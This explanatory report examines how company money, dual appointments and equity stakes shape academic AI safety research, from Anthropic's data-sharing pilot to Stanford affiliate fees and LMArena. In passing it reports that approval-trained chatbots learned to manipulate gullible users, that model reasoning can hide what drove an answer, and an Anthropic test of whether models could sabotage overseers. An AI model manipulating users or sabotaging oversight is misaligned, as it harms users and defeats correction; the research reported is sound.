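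The outside groups cannot check Claude's measurements, which can change with the wording of a question. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups had to practise on public conversations that differ from typical Claude use. Some questions then produced misleading categories, and Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford data. The sample also left out business customers.

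Anthropic made the final decision on what to share. It altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the categories in each study, mainly those describing how users got around its safeguards. Researchers who study safeguards would want those categories most, though publishing methods that work would be unwise.

Anthropic chose groups that it already knew and trusted to handle a pilot. Longpre and colleagues complained of this pattern. But one of their co-authors, Diyi Yang, heads the Stanford lab, so a group the company knows can still be critical of it.

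OpenAI's terms for a similar scheme give it more influence over what is published. OpenAI (2026) offered economists $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, to study usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. The economists design and carry out the analysis, but must share interim findings and publish through a review process agreed with OpenAI. The review's purposes include "appropriate context", which could cover a missing caveat or a headline the company dislikes. The call for proposals does not specify who would settle a disagreement.

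### The precedent: Meta and the 2020 election

Social media researchers had already tried working this closely with a company. Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to let outside academics study the effects of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the team of 17 academics and chose its other members.

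Three experiments, published in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023, changed what consenting users of Meta's platforms saw for about three months. One group saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. Meta removed reshared posts from another group's feeds. The last group saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. The changes clearly altered what people saw but had no measurable effect on how polarised they were.

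The academics had strong formal protections. They took no money from Meta for their work, registered their plans before the analysis, and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could ask for changes only on privacy or legal grounds. But Meta paid the research costs and decided how much staff time the project got, and its employees handled the raw data.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, found the research rigorous and trustworthy but, in a 2023 article in *Science*, advised against using the project as a model for later collaborations. Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission" because the academics were free only within limits Meta had set and depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and how the systems worked. Stroud and Tucker pointed to the protections they had negotiated. Outsiders could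 not have run these experiments without Meta's help.

A harder criticism came in 2024, when Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in people's feeds during the experiment. The study had therefore compared the time-ordered feed with this altered algorithm, and readers might wrongly conclude that the ordinary one was harmless. The academic authors replied that they had studied the algorithm as it was at the time, and had said in the paper that a different one might give different results. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not help readers who want to know about the algorithm in a normal month. Outside researchers face the same difficulty with AI models. When a chatbot stops answering a dangerous question, they often cannot tell whether the company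 has changed the model or added a filter in front of it.

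## How do company-sponsored university labs and affiliate programmes work?

Most company grants and credits open to academics last about a year and go to one research group. A company that wants a longer relationship with a university can help run a lab, donate the money for an institute, or pay a yearly fee to join a centre's affiliate programme. The table compares one example of each.

| | Joint lab: MIT and IBM | Donated institute: Facebook and Munich | Affiliate programme: Stanford's AI safety centre |
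|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses projects | The university and the company together | The institute, with comments from Facebook | Faculty, with suggestions from members |
| Who controls results | Both own the inventions; the lab publishes papers | The researchers, who need not report to Facebook | The university; members and the public get the same results |
| Company staff on site | Yes, as research partners | None on the advisory board | Visiting scholars, for an extra fee |
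| What the company gets | Joint research and an option to use inventions | Exchanges of views, and a better reputation | Recruiting, meetings, publicity and a say in research themes |

### The joint lab

In 2017 IBM pledged $240 million over ten years for the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, whereas OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium spreads $50 million over 15 institutions. An IBM vice president and MIT's dean of engineering co-chaired the lab, and each organisation planned to invite its scientists to propose joint projects, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The scientists worked at IBM's research lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and on the neighbouring MIT campus. MIT and IBM jointly own the resulting intellectual property, and IBM has an option to use it, according to the technology news site CIOL. These rights are much greater than a donor's and close to what a company might negotiate in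 a sponsored research agreement.

The lab funded more than 210 projects and 500 students and postdoctoral researchers, and the projects led to over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles, according to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*. Member companies used 54 of the lab's innovations. IBM Research's *Building the future of computing, together* counts more than 550 publications as joint work by MIT and IBM, so IBM staff may have co-written about a third of the articles.

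Young professors gain a lot from company-sponsored labs. MIT MechE's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab seed to signal* quotes one who called the lab's computing power and intellectual support "completely transformative". Some of the lab's work bears on safety, including one group's multi-year project on calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

IBM's employees also mentor students informally and routinely sit on their thesis committees. David Cox, the lab's IBM director, told IBM Research that the company was "more like an expansion of their community" than a sponsor. Students get good advice this way, but a company employee helps decide whether they receive a doctorate. A student whose results reflect badly on IBM's products might reasonably worry about having one on the committee, even if the committee is fair.

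In April 2026, MIT and IBM replaced their joint lab with a new one that also covers quantum computing (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*, 2026). The new agreement runs for ten years, with about half of the research on AI. IBM has also renewed partnerships with the University of Illinois and ETH Zurich, where it pays for professorships. Ten years is long enough for a professor to take on a doctoral student without worrying that the money will run out, which few of the gifts and grants in earlier sections allow.

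### The donated institute

In January 2019, Facebook announced $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. The institute would study topics such as safety, privacy and fairness. Facebook was then under heavy criticism over all three, so people asked whether an institute it funded could judge the company fairly.

Christoph Lütge, the business ethics professor who led an AI ethics institute funded by Facebook, defended its independence in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He said that written statements left the institute "entirely free" to choose its research, that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board, and that it was looking for other backers. He also said it would spend the money on temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers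 rather than permanent professorships, so it would be under less pressure to win a second grant and keep Facebook happy.

The announcement still gave Facebook a small part in the research. *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019) said the company would offer an "industry perspective" on research proposals, as *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence...* (Williams, 2019) pointed out. The university replied that researchers could ignore the advice. They could, but a young researcher on a temporary contract might find that harder than Lütge would.

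Other critics cared more about what Facebook gained from being associated with the work than about control. Julia Powles, a technology law scholar at the University of Western Australia, told Williams that funding research that helped insulate its business model was smart strategy for Facebook, and asked whether it was ethical. Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology did not know enough about the Munich institute to judge it, but warned universities about "ethics washing", in which companies try to hold off regulation by claiming to act ethically. Lütge accepted that some companies do this, but saw nothing unethical in Facebook improving its reputation if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer.

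The dispute reached the Bavarian parliament, where Verena Osgyan, a Green member, asked the state government for the wording of the contract. The science ministry replied that Facebook could have no influence of any kind. It also said that it did not have the exact text of the contract, and it cited the university's account of the terms (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019).

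Christian Kreiss, a professor at Hochschule Aalen, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that under the contract, the university needed Facebook's written approval to appoint a different director. Facebook could therefore keep a critic out of the post, so the ministry was wrong to rule out all influence. The clause gave Facebook no power over any particular paper, however, and the company may never have used it.

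The institute has since found the other backers that Lütge wanted. The IEAI website lists Meta, Fujitsu, IBM, the reinsurer Munich Re and Germany's research ministry among its past and current supporters. In July 2026 the institute joined a biomedical AI project with a total budget of €16.9 million from the European Union (IEAI, *AIRIS*, 2026).

An endowment would have protected the institute better from the start. Facebook's gift came to $1.5 million a year, and an endowment with a 4 percent annual payout would need $37.5 million to pay that indefinitely. A company can therefore launch an institute for a fifth of what it would cost to fund it permanently, so that it didn't have to ask for more.

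### The affiliate programme

Affiliate programmes are cheaper for a company than sponsored labs and involve more companies at once. UIDP (2017) distinguishes programmes that mainly build relationships, often through events, from those that focus on research. Stanford has more than 70 affiliate programmes, and the one at its safety centre combines some relationship-building with some research.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety sells three levels of membership, according to its *Industry Affiliates Program*. For $50,000 a year, a company gets invitations to events, its logo on display and a discount on some courses. The $150,000 level adds recruiting, yearly meetings with faculty and "engagement" with one research theme. The $300,000 level includes engagement with two themes, more meetings and a part in defining flagship projects that address "your organization's most pressing AI safety challenges".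 Companies at either of the higher levels can send a visiting scholar for another $75,000.

Stanford's policy gives members a weaker role than the sales brochure does. Under the policy, companies may suggest research, but the faculty choose the topics and the people and direct the work. A member that pays extra can ask that the money support a particular topic or professor, but the programme's director decides. The two documents are compatible if members help to frame a project and professors can refuse it, but a company that has read only the brochure may expect more influence than the policy allows.

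The Stanford Center for AI Safety used to offer members a seat on its board of advisers and a chance to "participate in the leadership of the Center" for $300,000 a year. Its current list of benefits doesn't include a board seat.

Stanford requires affiliate programmes to give results to members and non-members alike, so members are not supposed to get papers before anyone else. The Stanford AI Lab's separate programme does, however, offer members retreats, regular research updates, and informal contact with researchers. A company that talks to a professor every few months will often know about new work well before the paper appears. Google belongs to the AI Lab's programme but not to the safety centre's.

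Berkeley's BAIR Open Research Commons gives companies a larger part in choosing projects. The university's AI lab opened it in 2019 with Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and the chip company Wave Computing, and it was still adding members in 2024. Facebook planned up to eight projects a year for five years, each with a student, a professor and a Facebook researcher. According to Facebook AI (2019), a committee of Facebook scientists was to identify the projects, though each still needed a willing professor and student. Facebook could therefore shape what the researchers worked on, even though it expected them to publish everything and release their code.

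### Two sets of terms compared

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which studies both AI and its effects on society, has a much more expensive scheme for "founding members". The table compares the terms in *HAI Founding Members Program* with those of the safety centre's highest level.

| | AI safety centre, top level | HAI, founding member |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $300,000 a year | A "$5M annual membership" |
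| Length | Renewed yearly; the centre hopes for three years | Three years |
| Choice of research | Helps to define flagship projects; engages with two themes | Joint projects that match its "biggest R&D challenges" |
| Money reserved for the member's priorities | None from the basic fee | $1,155,000 a year |
| Company staff | Visiting scholars, for $75,000 extra | Visiting scholars, and mentors who work with doctoral students |

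HAI gives a member company more say than the safety centre does. The safety centre puts the basic fee into a shared programme, where members compete for the faculty's attention. HAI sets up a yearly fund, which it calls a wallet, for research and other activities that fit the member's own priorities. A professor will find a company's suggestion harder to ignore when it comes with a million dollars. But professors must still want to do the work, and Stanford's rules on open publication and academic freedom apply to both schemes.

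The company can direct the wallet, which is 23 percent of its fee if "$5M annual membership" means $5 million every year, or 69 percent if it means $5 million for all three years. HAI's separate corporate affiliate programme cost $1 million a year and included a $400,000 wallet, according to Stanford HAI (2022).

The University of San Francisco's Data Institute, which is not a safety centre, gives companies more control than either of these schemes. Members that pay for its postdoctoral programme can sit on the committee that hires the researchers, own the intellectual property they develop, and control their publications, according to the institute's *Become a Member*. On those terms, a member could stop a safety researcher from publishing a serious flaw in its product.

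### Do centres avoid offending their members?

Critics worry most about renewals. A centre uses membership fees to pay people, and a company can leave at the end of the year without giving a reason. When choosing next year's projects, the director may therefore consider which ones could drive a member away, even if no company has complained about a paper.

Stanford University says its rules for affiliate programmes leave no single company in charge. Every programme must have at least two corporate members and two faculty members. Stanford says corporate members sign largely uniform, mostly non-negotiable agreements and receive no deliverables. Anyone can read the results, and a company cannot suppress a paper, though it can leave the programme if it dislikes a finding.

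These rules protect well against a company that wants to suppress a result, but they do less about projects that nobody starts. Having several members helps with that only if the centre can afford to lose one. The safety centre's brochure lists two core members, the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the consultancy Accenture, and one associate member, NRI. If the core members pay $300,000 each and the associate pays $150,000, losing one core member would cost the centre 40 percent of its membership fees. Government agencies and charities also sponsor the centre, so the loss would be a smaller share of its total funding.

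The public evidence that funders silence critics consists mostly of individual cases, and none of those below involves an affiliate programme. In 2023 Joan Donovan, a disinformation researcher, accused Harvard of pushing her out after it received $500 million from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and Priscilla Chan. Donovan's team had been working on an archive of leaked Meta documents. Harvard said it could not find a faculty sponsor, according to the Tech Transparency Project. Donovan told Fortune (2023) that she had at one point raised $4.5 million to continue through 2024. Money may therefore not have been the obstacle, but that does not prove her account of Harvard's motives.

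A 2017 case is closer to what critics fear, though it happened at a Washington think tank rather than a university. Williams recounts that the think tank, which Google helped to fund, parted with a team of researchers after a senior staff member praised the European Union for fining Google. Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, concluded in 2019 that corporate efforts to shape academic research on AI ethics had been "extremely successful", according to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021).

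The evidence in defence of these programmes is mostly written rules and long lists of publications. The MIT-IBM lab's 1,500 articles show that its researchers could publish, but not which subjects they avoided. Asking researchers has not helped much either. The Stanford Daily contacted the 18 faculty members of the Stanford AI Lab about its affiliate programme for *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies*, and all of them were unaware of the programme, did not reply or declined to comment. Some may have been wary, but professors also often leave emails unanswered.

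Stanford requires each programme to report every year how much income it received and which of its professors also consult for, advise or own shares in a member. The programme doesn't have to put either on its public website. If Stanford published both, outsiders could see which centres depend heavily on their members and which have professors with other reasons to keep those members happy.

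## Can a professor work for a university and an AI company at once?

Yes, and in some computer science departments it is common. In January 2024, 19 of the 75 tenure-track professors at the University of Washington's Allen School also worked for companies such as Google Cloud, Meta and Nvidia, according to UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024). The two employers may want different things from the professor's time, students and inventions, and may disagree about what the professor can say in public.

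### How a dual appointment works

Many universities let professors spend about one day a week on outside work, usually consulting. American professors often have nine-month contracts, which leave their summers free. A professor who consults for a company one day a week during the academic year and works there full-time all summer spends about 40 percent of the working year on company work.

For *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research*, Patel, Rexford and colleagues (2019) interviewed senior people in universities, companies and government. They found that the usual arrangement had been one day a week plus the summer at the company, but professors now often split their time equally or gave the company four days and the university one. Some of these arrangements had no end date. The interviews could not show how common these arrangements were.

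In a dual appointment, unlike industry leave, the professor keeps working for the university throughout. UIDP (2020) reserves the term "joint employment" for a regular split between the two employers that lasts several years, which excludes consulting and sabbaticals. Joint employment may begin when the two employers recruit someone together, when a professor asks for it, or when a company buys a start-up.

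| | Outside work | Dual appointment | Industry leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the company | About a day a week, often plus the summer | A fixed share, often half or more | Usually all of it |
| Length | As long as the university approves | Several years, sometimes indefinite | Often two or three years at most |
| Pay | Full university salary, plus fees | A salary from each employer | Usually a company salary only |
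| Students | The professor supervises them as usual | The professor supervises them in the remaining time | The department needs a plan for them |

At the University of Washington, temporary leave can turn into a long-term dual appointment. Professors there normally cannot take more than two consecutive years of unpaid leave, according to department guidelines, but the Allen School obtained an exception. After the first two years, its professors can apply to spend up to a third of their time on leave with no time limit, or up to half for four years. The school reviews each case every year. After using up the four years, a professor must cut the leave to a third or resign half of the university post. Ruth Haddow, the invented professor who splits her week evenly, would eventually face that choice.

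Professors who take leave to work for a company still have a conflict of interest. The University of Chicago lets professors work full-time for a company on what it calls entrepreneurial leave, but they must still follow the university's conflict-of-interest policy.

UIDP's *Sample Waiver Letter* (2021) settles who owns inventions by having the university and the company each give up its claim to what the professor creates for the other. The letter sorts inventions partly by whose facilities the professor used, so a university project that runs on the company's computers is hard to classify. Patel and colleagues found several ways round this. Some professors work on separate topics for the university and the company, or put everything in the public domain. Others give the company a free, non-exclusive licence to their university work, which can also cover work they do with students.

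A company has more control over a professor's publications under a dual appointment than it would as a sponsor. A sponsor can usually review a paper and delay it, whereas a professor with a dual appointment may have signed an employee's contract that requires confidentiality and sometimes bans working for competitors. For *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*, Matthews (2018) asked DeepMind whether it restricted what its part-time professors could publish. The company said it did not influence whom they worked with elsewhere, but did not answer the question about publication.

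Students can sometimes use the company's data and computers through their professor, which may let them run experiments the university could not afford. But Patel and colleagues warn that a student's degree may then depend on staying on good terms with the company. Use of the university's equipment for company work is more restricted. A sample form from UIDP (2020) forbids it, except for limited uses the university has approved.

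### How many academics have two jobs?

The best figures come from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, who linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. Among those whose main job was at a university, the share with more than one job rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021. Secondary jobs in industry supplied 6.3 percent of their earnings in the first period and 7.6 percent in the second. Scientists in general showed no such rise.

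These figures probably understate the ties. The employment records leave out most consulting income, because companies report it on different tax forms. They also classify people by their best-paid job, so a professor who earns more from the company than from the university counts as an industry researcher. The figures may therefore miss many of the professors with the heaviest company commitments. But they may also include second jobs that aren't at AI companies.

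*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) used publication records to identify 3,965 AI researchers who worked with teams at both universities and companies. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that more than a third of language processing papers in 2024 had at least one author with a company affiliation. That figure reflects collaboration more than dual appointments, since it includes papers that professors wrote with full-time company staff.

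Professors disagree about whether companies still offer dual appointments. Sternlicht (2025) interviewed professors at several American universities for *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, and some had seen no change. Anasse Bari of New York University (NYU) thought dual appointments had declined because companies now offered millions of dollars for a full-time commitment. They could all be right about their own departments. The employment data can't resolve the disagreement because they end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

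### The 2018 dispute over dual affiliation

In July 2018 Facebook announced new AI labs and hired more professors part-time. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was also a professor at NYU and spent 80 percent of his time at the company. In the announcement (Facebook, 2018), LeCun named eight researchers, including himself, who divided their time between the company and six universities. He called the arrangement dual affiliation and compared it to the way many professors of medicine, law and business work.

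Benjamin Recht and Alexei Efros of Berkeley and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois replied in a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". They argued that dual affiliation harms students and hinders research and innovation, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Other academics joined in, and the argument soon covered professors' time, their freedom to criticise, and whether universities could keep them.

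LeCun said students would gain collaborators, computing power and experience of real problems. Facebook promised to support doctoral students, and its Paris lab was expanding one doctoral programme from 15 students to 40. He also said Facebook had a selfish reason to look after universities, because it hoped to hire their graduates. "That would be stupid if by establishing ourselves there, we kill the pipeline," he told Vanian (2018), in *Facebook's Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs*.

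The interviews by Patel and colleagues a year later gave the critics some support. Students who did not work on company-related problems quietly complained that they saw too little of their professors, and others might choose such problems to get more attention. These are anecdotes, but the incentive is clear, and more computing power would not remove it. Washington gives an additional university adviser to students who work with a professor on company research. This protects them from an adviser with divided loyalties but does not help students left out of the company work.

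A professor who gives a company 80 percent of the week has one day left for the university. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told Matthews that professors work with five to ten graduate students. If the professor split an eight-hour day evenly among ten students, each would get 48 minutes a week, and there would be no time left to teach, sit on committees or read a paper.

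LeCun answered that Facebook gave millions of dollars to the universities it hired from, so professors could spend less time raising money. That would help but could hardly make up for four lost days. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, suggested that professors split their time evenly instead. Washington's rules are closer to Etzioni's idea than to LeCun's own schedule. The critics are more convincing wherever a professor still has a full-sized research group.

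Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who spent most of his time at Facebook, told Axios that researchers there chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected badly on the company. Murray Shanahan, who worked at both DeepMind and Imperial College London, had worried about losing independence but reported "so far, so good" after a year. Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge, who was also Uber's chief scientist, said he would speak out if the company's actions fell below his ethical standards.

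These assurances came from people who were still on the payroll, and Shanahan's reached Matthews through DeepMind's spokeswoman. Moore was franker. He said he would speak up if a company did something really bad, but that complaining in public about smaller things did "not make good business sense". He was talking about universities' dealings with companies in general, but a professor who draws a company salary has more to lose. Martin Stratmann, the president of Germany's Max Planck Society, refused to allow any joint appointments because the society wanted to set its own ethical rules.

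Listeners may not know whom a professor with two employers is speaking for. Patel and colleagues found that some company contracts limit what professors can disclose, and that computer scientists did not generally list all their affiliations. A professor may also have to judge a paper from one of the company's competitors. None of this shows that dual affiliation has silenced anyone, though confidentiality clauses would hide such cases.

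In 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre. LeCun presented dual affiliation as an alternative to hiring so many people from one place, and told GeekWire that Facebook took only one or two people from each university. Ed Lazowska, a professor at the University of Washington, agrees on this point: "Having half a faculty member is better than having zero."

Washington is the best evidence for this view, since its 19 professors all kept their posts. If each gave a company half the week, the school would lose the equivalent of nine or ten full-time professors. That is a lot for a department of 75, but less than losing all 19. Nobody knows how many would otherwise have left. At Oxford, only three of the seven academics DeepMind recruited in 2014 also stayed on as professors.

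LeCun's career also supports his argument. According to Smith (2025), he planned to leave Meta (formerly Facebook) in November 2025, a month after it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. He kept his NYU post. A professor who had resigned from the university years earlier would have had no post there to return to. But dual affiliation can keep people at universities only if companies are willing to share them, and according to Bari, fewer now are.

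LeCun's strongest argument was that companies have engineers, data and computing power that universities lack. Even in 2019, Patel and colleagues estimated that renting the computers to train one leading language model cost tens of thousands of dollars.

To test whether company resources lead to better science, Yue compared papers that the same researcher wrote with a university team and with a company team. The company papers received between 12 and 44 percent more citations, depending on the method. Their topics also moved towards the company's interests and away from fields such as medicine and physics. The claim that dual affiliation hinders research therefore looks too strong, although critics were right to expect some research to be redirected.

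Citations are also a poor guide to what matters most in safety research, because nobody can cite a finding that a company keeps confidential.

### Safety researchers who held both roles

Several well-known safety researchers have combined a university post with work at a frontier lab, though some took leave from the university instead of working part-time at each. Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley, became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in early 2024 and kept her research group at the university. She told TechCrunch that the two jobs complemented each other because her group had long studied how machines can work out what people want.

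Dragan published in both roles. In late 2024, she and her colleagues at Berkeley reported that training a chatbot to win its users' approval can teach it to manipulate the most gullible of them. The following spring, she co-wrote DeepMind's plan for preventing the misuse of advanced AI and the loss of human control over it. The first paper describes a danger that any company selling a chatbot, including Google, would have to take seriously.

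Working at an AI company can let a professor do research that few university labs could. Roger Grosse's group at the University of Toronto had studied influence functions, a way of estimating which training examples most shaped a model's answer. At Anthropic in 2023, he and his colleagues applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

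Samuel Bowman of NYU joined Anthropic for a sabbatical in 2022 and later took leave from the university to stay at the company. In 2023, Miles Turpin, Bowman and two colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. They found this fault in one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Bowman's job at Anthropic therefore did not stop him from publishing a weakness in the company's own model, though OpenAI's model had the same weakness.

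David Duvenaud, also of Toronto, led a team at Anthropic during an extended sabbatical and then returned to the university. Writing as a university professor in early 2025, he criticized the direction of the whole industry. He and several colleagues outside the company argued that people could gradually lose influence over their economies and governments even if no AI system ever rebelled.

Grosse, Bowman and Duvenaud all co-wrote a 2024 Anthropic study that tested whether the company's models could sabotage the people overseeing them. It concluded that minimal safeguards were enough for the models of the time, but that stronger ones would probably be needed soon. That conclusion may well have been right, and the three professors' involvement makes it more persuasive. But they did the work for Anthropic, so a minister wanting an outside opinion on the company's models would have had to ask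 someone else.

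## What financial stakes do academic safety researchers hold in AI companies?

The best-documented stakes belong to professors who founded companies. Other academics advise companies in return for shares or fees. Nobody knows how common this is, because few professors publish what they own and employment records omit most consulting income.

A professor who earns fees from a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and one who owns shares in it also has a reason to want its value to rise.

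### How shares and fees pay out

| Form | How it pays | What happens to it if the company loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Founder shares | The founder gets a large stake for almost nothing and earns it over several years | It falls in proportion |
| Options | The holder can buy shares later at a price fixed now, and profits if they are worth more by then | It falls faster than the company's value, sometimes to nothing |
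| Adviser grant | An adviser earns a small stake in shares or options, often well under 1 percent, over a year or two | It falls like other shares or options |
| Consulting fee | The company pays cash for hours or a task | Nothing, once the company has paid |
| Expert retainer | The company pays regularly for the expert to be available | Nothing, unless the company ends the contract |

Someone who leaves a company early normally loses any unvested shares, meaning those not yet earned. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He was an employee, not an academic, but a professor with unvested shares would face the same choice between speaking now and waiting for the money.

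A fee doesn't depend on the company's value in this way. For example, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined its board that August, received $53,494, which he would have kept even if OpenAI had then lost half its value.

### What a 0.2 percent stake can cost

Suppose Ruth Haddow, the invented professor, also advises a start-up that sells AI models to hospitals. The company is worth $500 million and she owns 0.2 percent of it, so her stake is worth $1 million on paper. Her students discover that one of the models gives dangerous advice when a patient takes several medicines. If publishing the finding cuts the company's value by a fifth, to $400 million, Haddow's stake falls to $800,000.

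She has lost $200,000. If her university salary is also $200,000, the paper has cost her a year's pay. If the company had paid her a $10,000 consulting fee instead, she would have kept the fee and, at worst, lost the chance of another.

Options would make her finances more sensitive to the finding. Suppose she has the right to buy the same 0.2 percent at a price that values the company at $400 million. Before the paper, with the company worth $500 million, she could make a profit of $200,000, which is 0.2 percent of the $100 million difference. After it, she would make nothing. But if the company's value doubled to $1 billion, her profit would rise sixfold, to $1.2 million.

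Haddow probably can't sell her shares until the start-up goes public or another company buys it. Many start-ups fail before either happens, and in a sale the investors often get their money back before anyone else. If she thinks she has a one in four chance of ever collecting, the expected cost of publishing is $50,000, which is still three months' pay. She also can't remove the conflict by selling before she publishes, so it may last for years. Because investors set a private company's price when it raises money, she may be tempted to hold a paper back until after a funding round.

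Most safety papers would not change a company's value. The conflict of interest is most serious when a professor holds a stake in a company with one main product and is studying that product.

### Gray Swan and Together AI

Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models for weaknesses and sells software to block attacks on them. In May 2026 the company raised $40 million. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use Gray Swan's platform and that 11 recent system cards (the safety reports companies publish with new models) cite its work.

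The security company Gray Swan's sales depend on customers believing that AI models are easy to attack, so a researcher who owns shares in it gains from alarming findings about models in general. But the frontier labs are also customers, which gives that researcher a reason to be careful about embarrassing any one of them.

Kolter's website discloses his roles at Gray Swan, at the engineering company Bosch and at OpenAI, where he chairs the board's safety and security committee. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of his OpenAI appointment, *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*, also named the Gray Swan and Bosch posts. Neither source gives the size of his stake in Gray Swan or explains what happens when an OpenAI decision affects Gray Swan.

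OpenAI's non-profit reported on its tax return that directors disclosed their interests every year under a conflict-of-interest policy, and that it had no business dealings with directors or companies they control. A contract between Gray Swan and OpenAI's commercial arm might still not appear on the return, because the return covers the non-profit and its question about directors' companies applies only when ownership exceeds 35 percent.

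Percy Liang of Stanford co-founded Together AI, which rents out computing power for training and running AI models, particularly open-weight ones. He also directs a Stanford centre that evaluates models, including for safety, and helps produce an index that grades companies on how much they reveal about their models. Together AI benefits when customers choose open-weight models, so Liang has a financial interest in how those models compare with closed ones.

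*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) disclosed that Liang had been a co-founder of Together AI since July 2022. It also listed his consulting for Microsoft, which had ended that May, and a year at Google that ended in 2012. The team said it deliberately took a broad view of conflicts of interest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) repeated the Together AI disclosure, and Liang did not step aside from the work.

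Because of the disclosure, readers know what kind of bias to look for. In 2025, companies with open-weight models scored higher on average than those with closed ones, which suits Together AI's interests. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the best-known open-weight developers, averaged only 25 points out of 100. Together AI was not among the 13 companies graded. The team also published its criteria for all 100 indicators, so a sceptic can check the scores. It would be much harder to check a professor's private advice to a minister about open-weight models.

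Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan. He runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose lobbying arm helped draft SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Pirate Wires (2024) reported on 19 July that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, which had launched that week, and argued that the company seemed well placed to sell the kind of auditing data the bill would require.

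Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict, and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company also said that it took no position on the bill and would not design products to meet its auditing requirements. California's governor vetoed the bill that September, according to Fortune (2024).

The blog Astral Codex Ten puts the equity that Hendrycks gave up at about $20 million. The figure is necessarily rough, because shares in a private company have no market price, but few academics would give up that much to settle an argument about their motives. Hendrycks also told TIME that he advised Elon Musk's company xAI for $1 a year and held no equity in it. He may still want the companies he advises to succeed, but he no longer gains financially when their value rises.

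### How a Berkeley project became LMArena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 percent of their contests. The ranking became the standard way to compare chatbots, although it measures which answers people like rather than which models are safe.

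The project, by then known as LMArena, became a company in April 2025, according to Contrary Research. That month, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please voters. Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused LMArena of favouring a few large companies.

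The main complaint was that LMArena let some companies privately test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs in that period.

Choosing the best of several scores biases the result, because each score depends partly on which questions and voters a model happens to get. To measure this, the researchers entered two copies of the same model without telling LMArena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck could easily explain the gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

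The large companies also got more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the questions and votes, while 83 open-weight models shared less than a third. Companies can train on this data. When Singh and colleagues did so, their model's win rate on a test similar to the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They also found that LMArena had quietly stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

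The critics also had an interest, since several worked for Cohere, which enters its models in the Arena. They began the study after noticing that voters saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They disclosed all of this in the paper.

Arena (formerly LMArena) replied that any company could test several variants, and promised to state this in its rules and to mark retired models clearly. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would stay "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The Decoder reported that the team also pointed to its public code and data and said the paper contained factual errors.

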